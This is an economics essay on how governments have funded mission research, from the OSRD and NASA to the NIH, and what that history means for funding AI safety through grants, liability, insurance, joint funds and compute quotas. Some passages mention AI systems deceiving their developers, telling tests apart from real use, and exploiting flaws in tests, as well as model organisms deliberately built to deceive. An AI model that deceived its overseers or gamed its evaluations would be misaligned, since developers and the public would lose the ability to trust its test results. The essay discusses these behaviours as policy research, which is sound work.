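The Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) led America's civilian research effort in the Second World War. It began in June 1940, under another name, with eight people led by the engineer Vannevar Bush, and grew into a 1,500-person agency with a budget of billions. The armed forces helped it choose problems, and it hired universities and companies to solve them. *Crisis Innovation* (Gross and Sampat, 2022) credits this effort with advances in radar, mass-produced penicillin, a new malaria drug and atomic fission. OSRD also helped get inventions manufactured and used, which research funders often leave to industry.

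*America, Jump-Started* (Gross and Sampat, 2023) uses data on every OSRD-funded invention to study what happened after the war. Places that had done a lot of wartime research, including the areas around Boston and Silicon Valley, became centres of technology, with more inventions, high-tech start-ups and jobs until at least the 1970s. Later federal funding doesn't seem to explain this. Gross and Sampat think the clusters kept growing because researchers and companies benefited from being near each other.

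Local growth isn't the same as national growth, however. If an engineer moved from Chicago to Boston to work on radar, Boston's gain came at Chicago's expense. Because of the war, the military also became a large and reliable customer for the new electronics industry, so research funding may not explain all of the growth.

In his 1945 report to the president, *Science, the Endless Frontier*, Bush recommended a different approach for peacetime, in which the government would pay for basic research and leave applied research to industry. Nelson and Arrow later gave the economic reasons for a similar policy. Senator Harley Kilgore, who disagreed with Bush, wanted the government to fund applied research too, spread the money more widely around the country, and let politicians and ordinary people help set the agenda.

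Gross and Sampat see good reasons to treat a crisis differently. In peacetime, a government can look for research that markets neglect and wait decades for the benefits. In a war or a pandemic, it needs solutions to particular problems within months or years and has to rely mostly on existing knowledge. But in *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (2020) they warn against generalising too freely from the war. AI safety fits neither case neatly, because some risks may need answers soon, while for others, such as AI systems that deceive their developers, the basic knowledge may not exist yet.

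From 1940 the American patent office could order inventors to keep their applications secret. At the height of the Second World War, these orders covered more than half of patent applications in fields such as radar and cryptography, and up to 90% in some. Gross found that companies that didn't supply the government moved away from patenting in those fields, and that the orders held back later inventions. The orders also seem to have kept sensitive technology hidden, as intended. Anyone who funds research on how AI could help design a pathogen faces the same trade-off between keeping dangerous knowledge hidden and letting others build on it.

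### The space race

NASA's budget rose from about $7 billion in 1961 to $51 billion in 1966, in 2021 dollars. Kantor and Whalley (2025) found in *Moonshot* that the economic effects of this spending were modest, although people who want more public research often cite the Moon landing as proof that such spending makes the whole economy richer.

NASA gave contracts to places that were already good at the relevant technology and might have grown anyway, which makes the effect of its spending hard to measure. Kantor and Whalley needed a list of space technologies that didn't depend on NASA's choices, and found one in declassified CIA reports on the Soviet space programme. They searched American patents from before 1958 for the same technologies, to see which industries in which counties had a head start. They then compared these industries with others from 1947 to 1992.

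In *Technological spillovers*, a 2025 interview with the American Economic Association, Kantor and Whalley say that industries with a head start grew by 35% to 50% relative to the others. Other industries in the same counties didn't benefit, and neither did neighbouring counties. The contractors hired more people and produced more without becoming much more productive. This was still true in the early 1990s, so slow adoption of new technology probably doesn't explain the small productivity gains.

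Each dollar of space spending raised local output by about 30 cents. Florida State University (2026), where Kantor works, compares this with 60 to 80 cents for government spending in general. The estimate in Kantor and Whalley's 2023 draft was much higher, at $1.60, against about $1.80 in a comparable study of other spending, so the exact figure deserves little weight. In both versions, though, space contracts stimulated the economy no more than ordinary government spending.

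The study could have missed some spillovers because it left out research at universities and NASA's own centres, as well as effects on other countries and on industries outside manufacturing. It also compared counties with one another, so it couldn't detect a benefit that reached all of them equally, such as better weather forecasts from satellites.

Kantor thinks the effects were modest because the Moon programme mostly combined existing ideas and developed them faster. He would expect larger spillovers from research that adds to fundamental knowledge. Public research as a whole does seem to have high social returns. ITIF (2025) reports that *The Social Returns to Public R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2025) estimates a social return of 140% to 210% on non-defence federal research. That category includes medical research as well as space, so the average could be high even if the return on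 one mission was low.

Whalley argues that we should judge a mission by how much people value completing it. By that standard, an AI safety programme that prevented one engineered pandemic would be a great success even if no company ever used its discoveries for anything else. That standard also means that a government can't justify a poorly chosen safety mission by promising economic benefits.

### Does defence research displace private research?

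*The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen, 2025) uses data on industries in many rich countries and on individual French companies to examine whether public money for a mission replaces what companies would have spent anyway.

Governments may give more research money to industries that are already growing, which would make public money seem to attract private money. Moretti and colleagues therefore used changes in defence budgets, which depend more on wars, elections and terrorist attacks than on any industry's prospects. Aerospace always relies on defence money much more than textiles does. So when a country's defence research budget rose, they could predict each industry's increase from its usual share, without looking at how well it was doing that year.

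In an earlier draft covering 26 industries over 23 years, Moretti and colleagues found that 10% more public research led to 5% or 6% more private research. In American aerospace in 2002, $3 billion of defence research brought in an estimated $1.9 billion of private research, or 64 cents for every public dollar. Private research also rose in the same industry in other countries.

This seems to contradict Wallsten, who found that small-business grants replaced company spending dollar for dollar. The difference may be partly because industry-wide figures include companies that learn from their rivals' discoveries, whereas Wallsten looked only at companies that won grants. But this can't be the full explanation, because in the French data, public money attracted private money within individual companies. Moretti and colleagues suggest that public money may also pay for laboratories that companies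 then use for their own projects, or help companies that can't borrow.

Defence companies also have a reason to add their own money to publicly funded research, because they can hope to sell the result, such as a radar, to the same government. Most AI safety research, such as the study of deception in AI models, has no such buyer.

American defence research grew by a third in the three years after the attacks of September 2001, but Moretti and colleagues estimated in their draft that this raised annual productivity growth by only 0.005 percentage points. They didn't compare defence with other kinds of public research. Their results suggest that a government can pay for research it needs without driving out private research, but not that defence is a particularly good choice.

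### How closely health research follows need

The contrast between ranking by importance and looking for gaps in the market is clearest in health research. Deaths roughly measure a disease's importance, while spending on treatment indicates how much companies might earn from it. The main American funder, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), had a budget of $47.7 billion in 2023. It consists largely of institutes for particular diseases, and most of its research money goes to universities.

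Companies build on NIH-funded research. In *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2015) traced links from grants to company patents. They used quirks in the NIH's review rules that give some research areas more money for reasons unrelated to their promise. An extra $10 million in funding led to 2.3 company patents that would not otherwise have existed. A later estimate was 2.7.

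Patents are a poor measure of how much the NIH improves health, though. A patent might cover a drug that saves thousands of lives or one that never reaches a patient. Research that persuades doctors to stop using a harmful treatment might save many lives without producing a patent.

In *Healthcare Innovation Across the Racial Divide* (2025), Cabral, Gardenghi and colleagues compared public and private research on 96 diseases between 2000 and 2019. Companies don't publish their spending by disease, so the researchers counted company clinical trials instead. A disease with 1% more deaths got 0.25% more NIH money and 0.16% more company trials. At that rate, a disease that kills ten times as many people gets only about 78% more NIH money.

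The three-factor method would usually recommend a much bigger difference. If 1% more funding solved the same share of every disease, the best budget would be proportional to harm, so ten times as many deaths would justify ten times as much money. There are good reasons to depart from this, since some diseases are harder to study and others cause years of pain but few deaths. The estimate may also understate how far the NIH follows need, because Cabral and colleagues compared diseases with similar numbers of scientific papers. If deadlier diseases attract more papers, this comparison removes part of the effect of deaths on funding.

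Companies ran more trials for diseases with higher medical spending, while the NIH largely ignored spending. The NIH also gave more money to research on diseases that killed Black Americans at a higher rate than White Americans, and companies ran fewer trials for these diseases than deaths and spending would predict. So a funder that starts from public need can end up filling some of the gaps that the externality test is meant to identify.

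The NIH fills these gaps unevenly. Cabral and colleagues estimate that its extra money for these diseases made up only about 10% of the missing private spending but roughly 80% of the missing trials, because NIH research encourages companies to run trials of their own. The share of missing trials made up was at least 95% for HIV and schizophrenia but below half for hepatitis A. The study doesn't show whether the NIH was deliberately compensating for companies' choices or had other reasons.

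### What lobbying does to a ranking by need

Patients' groups also influence what the NIH funds. In *Can private money buy public science?*, Hegde and Sampat searched grant records for the names of 955 rare diseases to estimate how much funding each received between 1998 and 2008. According to a summary by NYU Stern, Hegde's business school, they found that lobbying affects NIH research grants.

Lobbying by patients could be harmful if it moves money from deadlier diseases to those with wealthy or well-organised patients. It could also be useful if patients know things that officials don't, for example that nobody is testing a promising treatment. Evidence that lobbying moves money doesn't show which of these is more common.

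Lobbying can change how officials decide what is important. Best (2012), in *Disease Politics and Medical Research Funding*, studied 53 diseases over 19 years. Groups that campaigned for a single disease won money for it. They also changed how the government distributed money across diseases and promoted measures for comparing them, so some of the pressure to rank diseases by need came from lobbyists.

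Companies have their own preferences about public research. *Public R&D and social challenges* (Foray, Mowery and Nelson, 2012) summarises Sampat's history of the NIH, which describes a long dispute over how to spend its budget. Members of Congress and disease groups tended to want research aimed directly at treatments. Many scientists wanted basic research, and so did the drug industry, which could use the results and didn't want the NIH developing treatments that would compete with its own. AI companies might similarly welcome public money for the basic science of neural networks but be less keen on public tests that could embarrass them.

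### Cancer drugs that take too long to test

Cancer kills so many people that it would come near the top of any ranking by disease burden, but such a ranking would miss a gap in cancer research. Companies and governments already spend heavily on cancer, yet Budish, Roin and Williams (2015), in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, found that companies favour drugs they can test quickly over drugs that need long trials.

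To show that a drug extends life, researchers must wait to see how long patients live. For people with advanced cancer this may take months, but a trial of a drug that prevents cancer could take well over a decade. Companies usually apply for a patent before the trials begin, so a longer trial leaves them less time to sell the drug without competition.

Suppose a patent lasts 20 years and a drug earns £100 million for each year it is sold under patent. A drug that spends five years in trials earns £1.5 billion, while one that spends fifteen years earns £500 million. If the second drug cost £600 million to develop, no company would make it, even if it would save more lives.

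Ranking diseases by deaths might lead a government to spend more on cancer, but it wouldn't help the government choose between prevention and another late-stage drug. A three-factor ranking could make things worse by lowering cancer's score because it is already well funded. A funder could solve this by ranking treatments for early and late cancer separately, and asking what companies can profit from would give it a reason to divide the topic that way.

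Budish and colleagues discuss three remedies. Regulators could accept surrogate endpoints, which are earlier signs that a drug works, instead of waiting for data on deaths. Governments could subsidise the neglected research or change the design of patents.

The best remedy depends on why companies avoid long trials. Besides the patent problem, Budish and colleagues consider whether companies may care too little about the distant future. If so, longer patents would help less. A company that discounts future income by 20% a year values £100 million in twenty years at £2.6 million today. A subsidy during the trial would help such a company more.

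### Should governments repair markets or shape them?

The economist Mariana Mazzucato thinks that repairing market failures is too modest an aim for governments. The idea of a market failure assumes that a market already exists, but there was no market for satellite navigation or the internet when the American government paid for the early research. Mazzucato argues that governments should choose a direction and then use research grants, purchases and regulation together to get companies to invest in it. The RSA's *Mission-Oriented Innovation Policy* similarly argues for building policy around concrete problems instead of economic growth in general.

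The externality test can also justify public missions. No company would have paid to send people to the Moon, so Apollo would pass if Americans valued the landing at more than it cost. National defence passes for the same reason.

Mazzucato's argument works better against another part of the test, the chance that a company would do the research anyway. Officials using the test estimate this chance as if it were fixed, but they can often change it. Project B in the earlier example has a 20% chance of going ahead without public money. Suppose B is a new way to evaluate AI models, and a law requiring such evaluations raises that chance to 80%. The gain from a grant then falls from £2.1 million to £0.3 million, because companies now have a reason to pay for the research themselves. A funder that considered only grants would miss the option of changing the law.

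Critics reply that missions are easy for interest groups to capture. Foray and colleagues cite American agricultural research, where farmers strongly influence what the states fund. They think when established companies gain this kind of influence, public money tends to go to small improvements in existing products. Defence research has created large groups of voters and companies that depend on continued spending, whether or not a weapon is still worth developing.

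Programmes without a public mission can also be captured. Opponents of the ATP called it corporate welfare, even though its rules were supposed to exclude research that companies would do anyway. But a programme with a mission may be easier to defend after it has stopped being useful, because a politician who cuts it can be accused of not caring about cancer or national security.

A failing mission is also hard to stop if nobody measures its effects. Kantor said that nobody had looked at the economic effects of the space race in this way before, although politicians had cited them for decades. Advocates tend to cite the internet and say less about missions that disappointed. In 1971 President Nixon called for an effort to conquer cancer like those that had split the atom and reached the Moon. President Obama started a cancer "moonshot" in 2016, and President Biden renewed it in 2022.

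Funding research to serve a mission and funding it to correct a market failure are more compatible than this debate implies. Foray and colleagues criticise economists for paying too little attention to missions, but their guideline for public funding is close to the externality test. Richard Nelson, one of Foray's two co-authors, also wrote the 1959 paper on market failure. A government could choose a mission by its importance and use the externality test to decide which parts of it need public money.

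### Which lessons apply to AI safety?

Foray and colleagues think that the Manhattan Project and Apollo are poor models for most modern problems. Each had a single technical goal, so it was clear when the programme had succeeded. The government paid for all the research and used the results itself, so it didn't have to persuade anyone else to adopt them. Climate change and most of AI safety differ in all these ways.

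They draw more useful lessons from research on farming, health and energy. The table compares the main conditions for success with the state of AI safety research.

| Condition | Earlier experience | AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Users want the results | The military bought the weapons it paid to develop | AI companies decide which safety methods to use |
| Public money goes where companies won't invest | Basic research and early prototypes | Possible, but companies keep many of their plans secret |
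| Others can use the results | Public seed lines helped new companies enter the hybrid seed industry | The American AI center has stopped publishing; Britain decides project by project |
| Several approaches compete | Many laboratories worked on each health problem | Britain's Alignment Project funds 60 projects |
| Funding is stable | Changing goals and budgets weakened American energy research | Britain has plans until 2029/30; America has a stopgap budget |
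| Users advise but don't control | Farmers gained too much influence over American research | AI companies know the most, and some pay part of the cost |

Demand is probably the biggest problem. A farmer has good reason to plant seeds that produce more wheat, but an AI company may have little reason to adopt a safety method that makes its model slower or more expensive. Governments can create some demand by refusing to buy AI systems that haven't passed certain tests. But government purchasing has less influence on AI than it had on early semiconductors, when the military was a major customer, because most AI customers are businesses and private individuals, who may not ask for the same tests.

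The balance between public and private money is also very different in AI. NASA received over 0.7% of American GDP in the mid-1960s, or roughly $210 billion a year today, while the American AI center has $10 million. American companies invested about 33 times as much in AI in 2024 as the federal government spent on non-defence AI research in fiscal 2025. A public programme of this size can't direct the field as NASA did. It would achieve more by funding research that companies aren't doing and moving on when they take over a topic, as they did with learning from human feedback. Foray and colleagues expect private money to replace public money as a technology matures, but they warn that the timing is very hard to predict.

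A mission approach makes more sense for the parts of AI safety where governments are themselves important users. They buy vaccines and run armies, so they could fund research on countermeasures to AI-designed pathogens, or on the reliability of military AI, and then use the results. The fast development of Covid-19 vaccines under Operation Warp Speed, which the American government modelled on the Manhattan Project, is an encouraging precedent. But Gross and Sampat point out that the pandemic raised dozens of other problems that might have benefited from a similar effort but didn't get one.

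Even when a mission is well designed, it is very hard to measure whether an AI safety programme is working. Suppose there is a 2% chance of an AI disaster each year, and a research programme cuts it to 1%. That would be a major achievement, but the chance of getting through ten years without a disaster would rise only from 82% to 90%, so a safe decade would be weak evidence that the programme had worked.

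Funders will therefore have to rely on indirect measures, like the surrogate endpoints in cancer trials. For example, they could measure how often a new method catches deception in model organisms, the AI systems that researchers deliberately build to misbehave. Doctors are careful with surrogate endpoints because a drug can shrink a tumour without helping the patient live longer. Similarly, a method that catches deliberately built deception might fail on a model that learned to deceive by itself. Funders can reduce this risk by paying separate teams to build the test models and the detection methods, and by changing the tests often.

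## What AI companies cannot earn back from safety research, and the remedies

An AI company may neglect safety research because it won't have to pay for the harm its systems cause, because rivals would copy the results, or for other reasons. These problems need different remedies, and a research grant is only one of them. If the problem is that the company won't have to pay for harm, a law requiring it to compensate victims may work better than a grant.

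### Harm that a company will never pay for

Suppose an AI company has assets of $20 billion and a 1% chance of causing an accident that does $100 billion of damage to other people. Research that costs $300 million would halve that chance. On average it would prevent $500 million of damage, so it is worth doing. But the company can't lose more than $20 billion, so the research is worth only $100 million to it, even if courts always make it pay as much as it can.

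Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) considered which AI companies could pay a $20 billion claim, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover. In mid-2025 Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could. Smaller startups such as Mistral and Cohere probably couldn't, while OpenAI and Anthropic might have been able to if investors had put in more money. AI companies have grown quickly since then, but no company could pay for the worst accidents. American policymakers value a life at $10 million, so an accident that killed a million people would cost $10 trillion.

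Trout doubts that this is the industry's main problem, though. Trout thinks Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI would not behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents, because they believe they are racing for an enormous market and perhaps for control of humanity's future.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models such a race between three AI companies. A catastrophe at any of them ruins all three, but each company considers only its own loss, so it counts a third of the danger its speed adds. Each also hopes to win the market by finishing first. As a result, they get through the most dangerous period of AI development in 18 months, compared with 69 months if they agreed on a common limit on capability research.

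Racing for the market and ignoring rivals' losses both add to the risk. The ignored losses account for about 35% of the extra risk from racing when the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, and about 56% when that chance is 25%. These shares are averages because the result depends on which cause Gan removes from the model first. The model includes only the three companies, so even the common limit doesn't account for harm to the public.

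### Findings that rivals use free

Knowledge spillovers reduce the private return to most research, but they are a bigger problem for some safety research than for product research. A company that discovers how to make a chatbot write better code can win customers before its rivals catch up, but few customers will switch to a company because it was the first to discover how to prevent a very rare disaster.

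If a new way of monitoring AI agents cost $50 million to develop and saved each of five companies $20 million in losses, together they would save $100 million. But any company that paid for the development alone would lose $30 million, and keeping the method secret wouldn't raise its own savings above $20 million.

Trout expects the shortage to be worst for exploratory research, which has high initial costs and results that others can easily use. Companies have already put a lot of effort into refining reinforcement learning from human feedback. Other fields are much newer, such as research on how to use AI models safely even when they can't be trusted, which Trout reckoned was less than a year old.

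### Safety that a supplier cannot charge for

Many businesses build products on an AI model they buy from a supplier. The supplier can do safety work that benefits these clients without collecting its full value. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models this with one supplier and several competing clients.

The clients could be travel agencies that use a chatbot to answer customers. The chatbot cuts their costs, but it sometimes gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, which damages the agency's reputation. The agencies bear the cost of these mistakes and the supplier doesn't. Events happen in this order:

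1. The supplier decides how much safety training to give the model. This helps every client.
2. The supplier bargains with each client separately over a fee.
3. Each client decides how much safety training to add for its own use.
4. The clients decide how much to sell, which determines their prices.

Tsoy solves the model backwards from the last step, because each decision depends on what people expect to happen next. In that last step, a client with lower costs sells more, partly by taking customers from its competitors.

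At the third step, clients compare the cost of more training with the accidents it would prevent. The cost of accidents for each unit a client sells is:

*b* / (*k* + *n*<sup>*ρ*</sup>)<sup>*β*</sup>

Here *k* is the number of training examples the client adds, *n* is the number the supplier used, and *b* measures how expensive accidents are. The exponent *β* measures how quickly more training reduces accidents. The exponent *ρ* is between 0 and 1 because the supplier's examples are less relevant to the client's business. If *ρ* is 0.5, for example, 10,000 of the supplier's examples are worth 100 of the client's own.

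Each client adds safety training examples until the total reaches the level most profitable for that client. If the supplier adds more, the client adds that many fewer, and total safety doesn't change. The supplier can raise total safety only by adding so many that clients no longer add any themselves.

At the second step, the supplier and each client divide the client's gain from using the model. If they have equal bargaining power and the client pays a fixed subscription, each gets half. If the client pays for each use instead, the supplier collects less, because the fee raises the client's costs and the client loses some sales to competitors.

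This explains why the supplier may do too little at the first step. Suppose it has ten clients, and $6 million of extra safety training would save each of them $1 million. The total gain is $10 million, but the supplier collects only $5 million of it, so it doesn't do the training. The clients would be better off if they paid for the training together, but they bargain separately, and only after the supplier has decided how much to spend.

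The clients have the opposite problem, because together they spend more on safety than would maximise their industry's profits. When one travel agency makes its chatbot safer, its costs fall and it takes customers from the others, so part of its gain comes at their expense. With five clients whose services are moderately similar (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), a cut in one client's costs is worth about 2.3 times as much to that client as to the whole industry. If doubling the training halves the cost of accidents, each client aims for about 1.5 times as much training as would maximise the industry's profits.

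Customers also gain from the lower prices that lower costs bring. With those gains included, the five clients in this example do slightly less than would be best for society, and they would do too much only if there were at least eight of them. Even this calculation leaves out the harm that accidents do to customers.

The supplier may also do too much safety work, because clients that compete hard may pay it for more than is best for their industry. In the example with five clients, this happens if the supplier does all the safety training and collects more than about 43% of the gains.

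Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. The model assumes that accidents become less costly in a predictable way as training increases, and that the businesses using the AI bear those costs. Neither assumption is likely to hold for an AI system that deceives its developers or helps someone make a pathogen. The model therefore helps explain how much companies will spend on preventing bad legal advice, but is of little use for understanding the research that might prevent a disaster.

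### Claims that buyers cannot check

A supplier that makes its model safer can charge more only if buyers believe the model is safer. Suppose a safer model costs an extra $2 per user, and buyers would pay an extra $5 for it. If they can't tell it from an ordinary model, a careless supplier can make the same claims without spending the $2. Buyers then have no reason to pay more, so neither supplier has a financial reason to make its model safer.

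Trout thinks consumers can judge the everyday reliability of chatbots fairly well, because reviewers publish comparisons of how often chatbots make things up. Businesses have a harder task, because an AI system they use throughout their operations may fail in ways they can't foresee, and they know little about how the supplier trained it.

Even an honest supplier may be unable to prove that its model is safe. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) found that reliable testing before release had become harder, because models now more often distinguish tests from real use and more often exploit flaws in the tests. A law that forced companies to publish their test results wouldn't remove the need to develop better tests, since the results might be misleading.

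### Benefits that cross borders

If researchers in one country find a way to stop AI agents from attacking power grids, people everywhere benefit. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) compares AI safety with a stable climate and the eradication of a disease. The team, which included researchers from Oxford, the Carnegie Endowment and Tsinghua University, warns that governments as well as companies may spend too little on safety because they hope to benefit from what others do.

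But a large country may find it worthwhile to pay alone. The £5 million project that failed a British appraisal earlier, because too little of its benefit went to UK residents, would pass in a country that received £10 million of the benefit. Blomquist and colleagues call such countries a "privileged group", a term from the economist Mancur Olson. The United States could be in this position for much AI safety research, because it has many of the leading AI companies and a large population to protect.

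Some safety research also makes AI more capable, so a government may not want to share it with a military rival. A few countries build the most advanced AI, while most only use it. A handful of governments could therefore decide which risks get attention, and they may overlook problems that mainly affect other countries. A powerful country that acts alone may also encourage others to race against it.

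### Why companies do some of the work anyway

Companies have good commercial reasons to prevent frequent, visible failures. Customers dislike chatbots that make things up, and unreliable answers discourage banks from using AI in their main business. The company that solved this problem would gain a large advantage, so Trout expects companies to work on it without public money. They have less commercial reason to prevent rare disasters, because doing so doesn't make a product noticeably better.

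Reputation is a weaker motive for safety than it may appear. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the whole American nuclear industry faced a backlash, including companies that had run their plants well. A similar AI accident might hurt every AI company, so the careless company would bear only part of the damage while keeping everything it had saved by cutting corners.

Regulation and the threat of it also encourage safety work. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated plans for managing serious risks in 2025. Most such measures are voluntary, but a few governments have begun to make them legal requirements. In September 2026, six leading AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but, as Gan points out, sets no penalties.

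Trout also cites a survey in which 70% of machine learning researchers wanted AI safety research to be given higher priority. When the question gave biased decisions as an example of a safety problem, about as many wanted higher priority, but fewer wanted "much more". Trout takes this as a sign that research on catastrophes is especially neglected. The survey is only weak evidence of that, because it measured researchers' opinions rather than company spending.

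### Liability and insurance

The most direct remedy for harm to third parties is to make the companies that cause it pay for it. This doesn't require officials to choose research projects, and it gives companies a reason to use safety methods as well as discover them.

Under a negligence rule, a company pays for harm only if it was careless, and courts often decide this by comparing it with the rest of the industry. A company that does what its competitors do may then owe nothing, even if all of them do too little. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, so it has a reason to look for better methods than the industry currently uses.

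Neither rule helps much with slow or widespread harms, such as the decline of local news, because victims may not know who caused them. Neither makes a bankrupt company pay in full. Liability also doesn't reward a company for sharing what it learns, because making a competitor safer doesn't reduce the company's own legal bills.

Insurance could make more money available to victims, but it also creates moral hazard, because a company that doesn't bear its own losses has less reason to prevent them. Insurers can counter this by inspecting their clients, charging careful companies less, and refusing to cover companies that don't take certain precautions. Trout argues that insurance can make an industry safer overall when these efforts outweigh the moral hazard, and that the risk of an AI catastrophe is a promising case for this.

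Trout doesn't expect this to happen without a law. If the law required many companies to buy about $100 million of general AI cover, insurers would compete for business and probably exclude catastrophes. The largest AI companies would insure themselves through their own subsidiaries. Trout would instead require a few leading developers to buy at least $2 billion of cover for specific catastrophes, and ban them from using their own subsidiaries to provide it.

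Insurers that Trout spoke to would probably charge 6% to 10% of the sum insured for a few hundred million dollars of such cover. At the same rate, a $2 billion policy would cost $120 million to $200 million a year. But most insurers would probably refuse to cover more than about $500 million. Trout would prefer the AI companies to form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. If they couldn't agree on one, the government could make existing insurers offer cover together.

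A mutual could also pay for shared research. Suppose five AI companies each have a 1% chance of causing a $100 billion accident, and a $30 million research project would halve the chance for all of them. An insurer that covered one company for up to $2 billion would save $10 million on average, so it wouldn't pay for the research. A mutual that covered all five companies for up to $2 billion each would save $50 million on average, which is more than the project would cost. The knowledge spillovers would then mostly benefit companies that had helped pay for the work.

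But the limit on the policies also limits the research the mutual would fund. If the project cost $300 million, the mutual wouldn't fund it, even though it would prevent $2.5 billion of damage on average. Trout argues that this matters less than it seems, because beyond a certain point, larger possible losses probably don't make insurers or their clients much more careful. That may be true of inspections and routine precautions, which cost about the same whatever the size of the accident, but it is less convincing for research, where more money could usually pay for another project.

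The American nuclear industry provides a precedent. After Three Mile Island, plant operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. They also formed a mutual insurer, which requires its customers to join the institute and uses the inspections to set prices. Trout considers this an unusually successful case of an industry regulating itself. However, a conventional insurer covered the operators before the accident and didn't prevent it. The government could also take away an operator's licence, so it is hard to know how much of the later improvement came from insurance.

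Insurers would struggle to price AI risks. They have done reasonably well with known risks that they couldn't measure precisely, such as nuclear accidents, but risks they hadn't considered, such as the attacks of September 2001, caught them by surprise. They also can't insure against human extinction, although measures that prevent smaller disasters may make extinction less likely too.

Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup that sells AI insurance, but says the company didn't fund the paper. Trout still doesn't present insurance as a replacement for public funding. An insurer has little reason to pay for research on a completely new way of building AI if it wouldn't affect the products it covers today, and Trout writes that public grants "remain essential" for correcting the shortage of exploratory research.

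### Joint industry funds

AI companies could also share the cost of research without an insurer. In the earlier example of a $50 million monitoring method, a fund that collected $10 million from each of the five companies would leave each $10 million better off.

Getting every company to join would be difficult, because a company that stayed out would still get the full $20 million benefit without paying if the fund published its results. The fund could share results only with members, which would make the method a club good, meaning that many can use it at once but non-payers can be excluded. That would encourage companies to join, but it would also exclude smaller developers, universities and the public bodies that check AI companies' work. With a compulsory levy, the fund could publish everything without losing contributions.

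The companies already have an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, but Trout thinks it is still far from resembling the nuclear operators' institute. Competition law can also make companies wary of cooperating, even on safety.

A fund run by companies would probably choose research that reduced their own losses. It might pay for better ways to monitor agents, but it would have less reason to study harms that nobody could trace to a particular company. It would also have a conflict of interest in funding tests that might show its members' products to be dangerous. A government could address these problems by collecting the levy and letting an independent body choose the projects. The fund would then be much like a public research programme that the industry pays for.

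### Required shares of computing power

Governments could instead require AI companies to devote a minimum share of their computing power to safety research. Gan's model, mentioned earlier, suggests what this might achieve by moving computing power from customers to safety research. It covers the period from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At the start, a company puts 50% of its computing power into making AI more capable, 5% into safety research and 45% into serving customers. With this split, the period lasts 18 months.

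In the model, the danger at any moment is:

(danger from current systems + danger per advance × speed of advance) × *e*<sup>-*S*</sup>

*S* is the company's stock of safety knowledge. A year of research at the 5% share adds about one unit to *S*, which cuts all later danger by about 64%.

Because the extra computing power would otherwise have served customers, AI becomes more capable at the same rate as before. Customers lose services worth 11.5% of what they would have received during the period. If the company puts a constant 14.8% of its computing power into safety, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%. If it starts by putting in more than a third and gradually returns to 5%, the chance falls to 51%. If the chance of catastrophe is 25% to begin with, the same approach reduces it to 14%.

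Both falls come from the same proportional cut in danger, though they differ in size. Gan adds up the danger over the whole period into a total, *H*, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 - *e*<sup>-*H*</sup>. The research cuts *H* by about 49% in both cases, from 1.39 to 0.71 and from 0.29 to 0.15.

Early research helps more because the knowledge reduces the danger for the rest of the period. Customers also give up less, since the company has less computing power and weaker models at the start. But most of the 24-percentage-point fall from 75% comes from doing more safety research, and better timing contributes about 7 points.

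The results depend heavily on how much customers give up. If they gave up three times as much, the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 36%, and if they gave up six times as much, it would fall to about 30%.

The most important assumption is how well safety research works. Gan sets this so that pausing development for 12 months at the start would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. Both figures are forecasters' judgements, not measurements, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that the danger ends when the period does.

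It might be better to take the computing power from capability research than from customers. This depends partly on how much a company already spends on that research, because small cuts to a large budget cause less delay. In the model, cutting capability research is cheaper when that research uses more than about 64% of computing power. Anthropic's accounts show that at least 73% of its spending on computing in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. Those uses include serving free users and the company's own use of its models, so the share for research could be below 64%.

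Enforcement could be difficult. Gan assumes that a regulator can see exactly how a company uses its computing power, but safety research and capability research often look alike. A company could meet its target by relabelling work it was going to do anyway, such as making its chatbot follow instructions better. A fixed rule also works less well if safety research makes AI more capable. In Gan's tests, not knowing in advance how safety research works could raise the chance of catastrophe by up to 5.9 percentage points with this spillover, compared with at most 0.15 points without it.

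A required share also doesn't make companies publish, so they might duplicate one another's work. Each would still prefer safety work that helped its own products. In Gan's model of the race, making all three companies put 25% of their computing power into safety lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 54%, while the common limit on capability research lowers it to 4%. If Gan's assumptions are roughly right, persuading companies to slow down together would reduce the risk far more than making them put more computing power into safety.

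### Where public research money is still needed

The table compares public research funding with the remedy that deals most directly with each problem.

| Why companies do too little | Most direct remedy | Remaining need for public research money |
|---|---|---|
| Others bear the harm | Liability and insurance, with safety rules for harm that companies couldn't pay for | High if nobody knows how to prevent the harm |
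| Rivals use the findings | A joint fund or mutual insurer | High for exploratory research, lower for work that soon helps the members |
| The supplier can't charge clients for safety | Agreements between clients, or minimum standards | Low |
| Buyers can't check safety claims | Independent audits | High for inventing reliable tests, low for running them |
| Other countries share the benefit | Agreements between governments | High, although countries may need to share the cost |

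Public research money is least needed for the problem in Tsoy's model, because minimum standards or fines could raise safety there without it, although very strict ones might drive the supplier out of business. If clients are adding safety training of their own, subsidising the supplier wouldn't change total safety, because the clients would respond by doing less. Subsidising the clients would work better, but it would mean paying businesses to fix problems in their own products.

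Public money is most useful when nobody knows the solution, because a law can make companies use an existing safety method but can't make them discover a new one. In the first example, research that cost $300 million was worth $100 million to the company. If the research would only adapt a known method to the company's systems, the government could require it. If the method didn't exist, the government might have to pay, but it could offer slightly more than $200 million and let the company pay the rest. It would have to pay more for a method rivals could copy, or one that might make the company's own products look unsafe.

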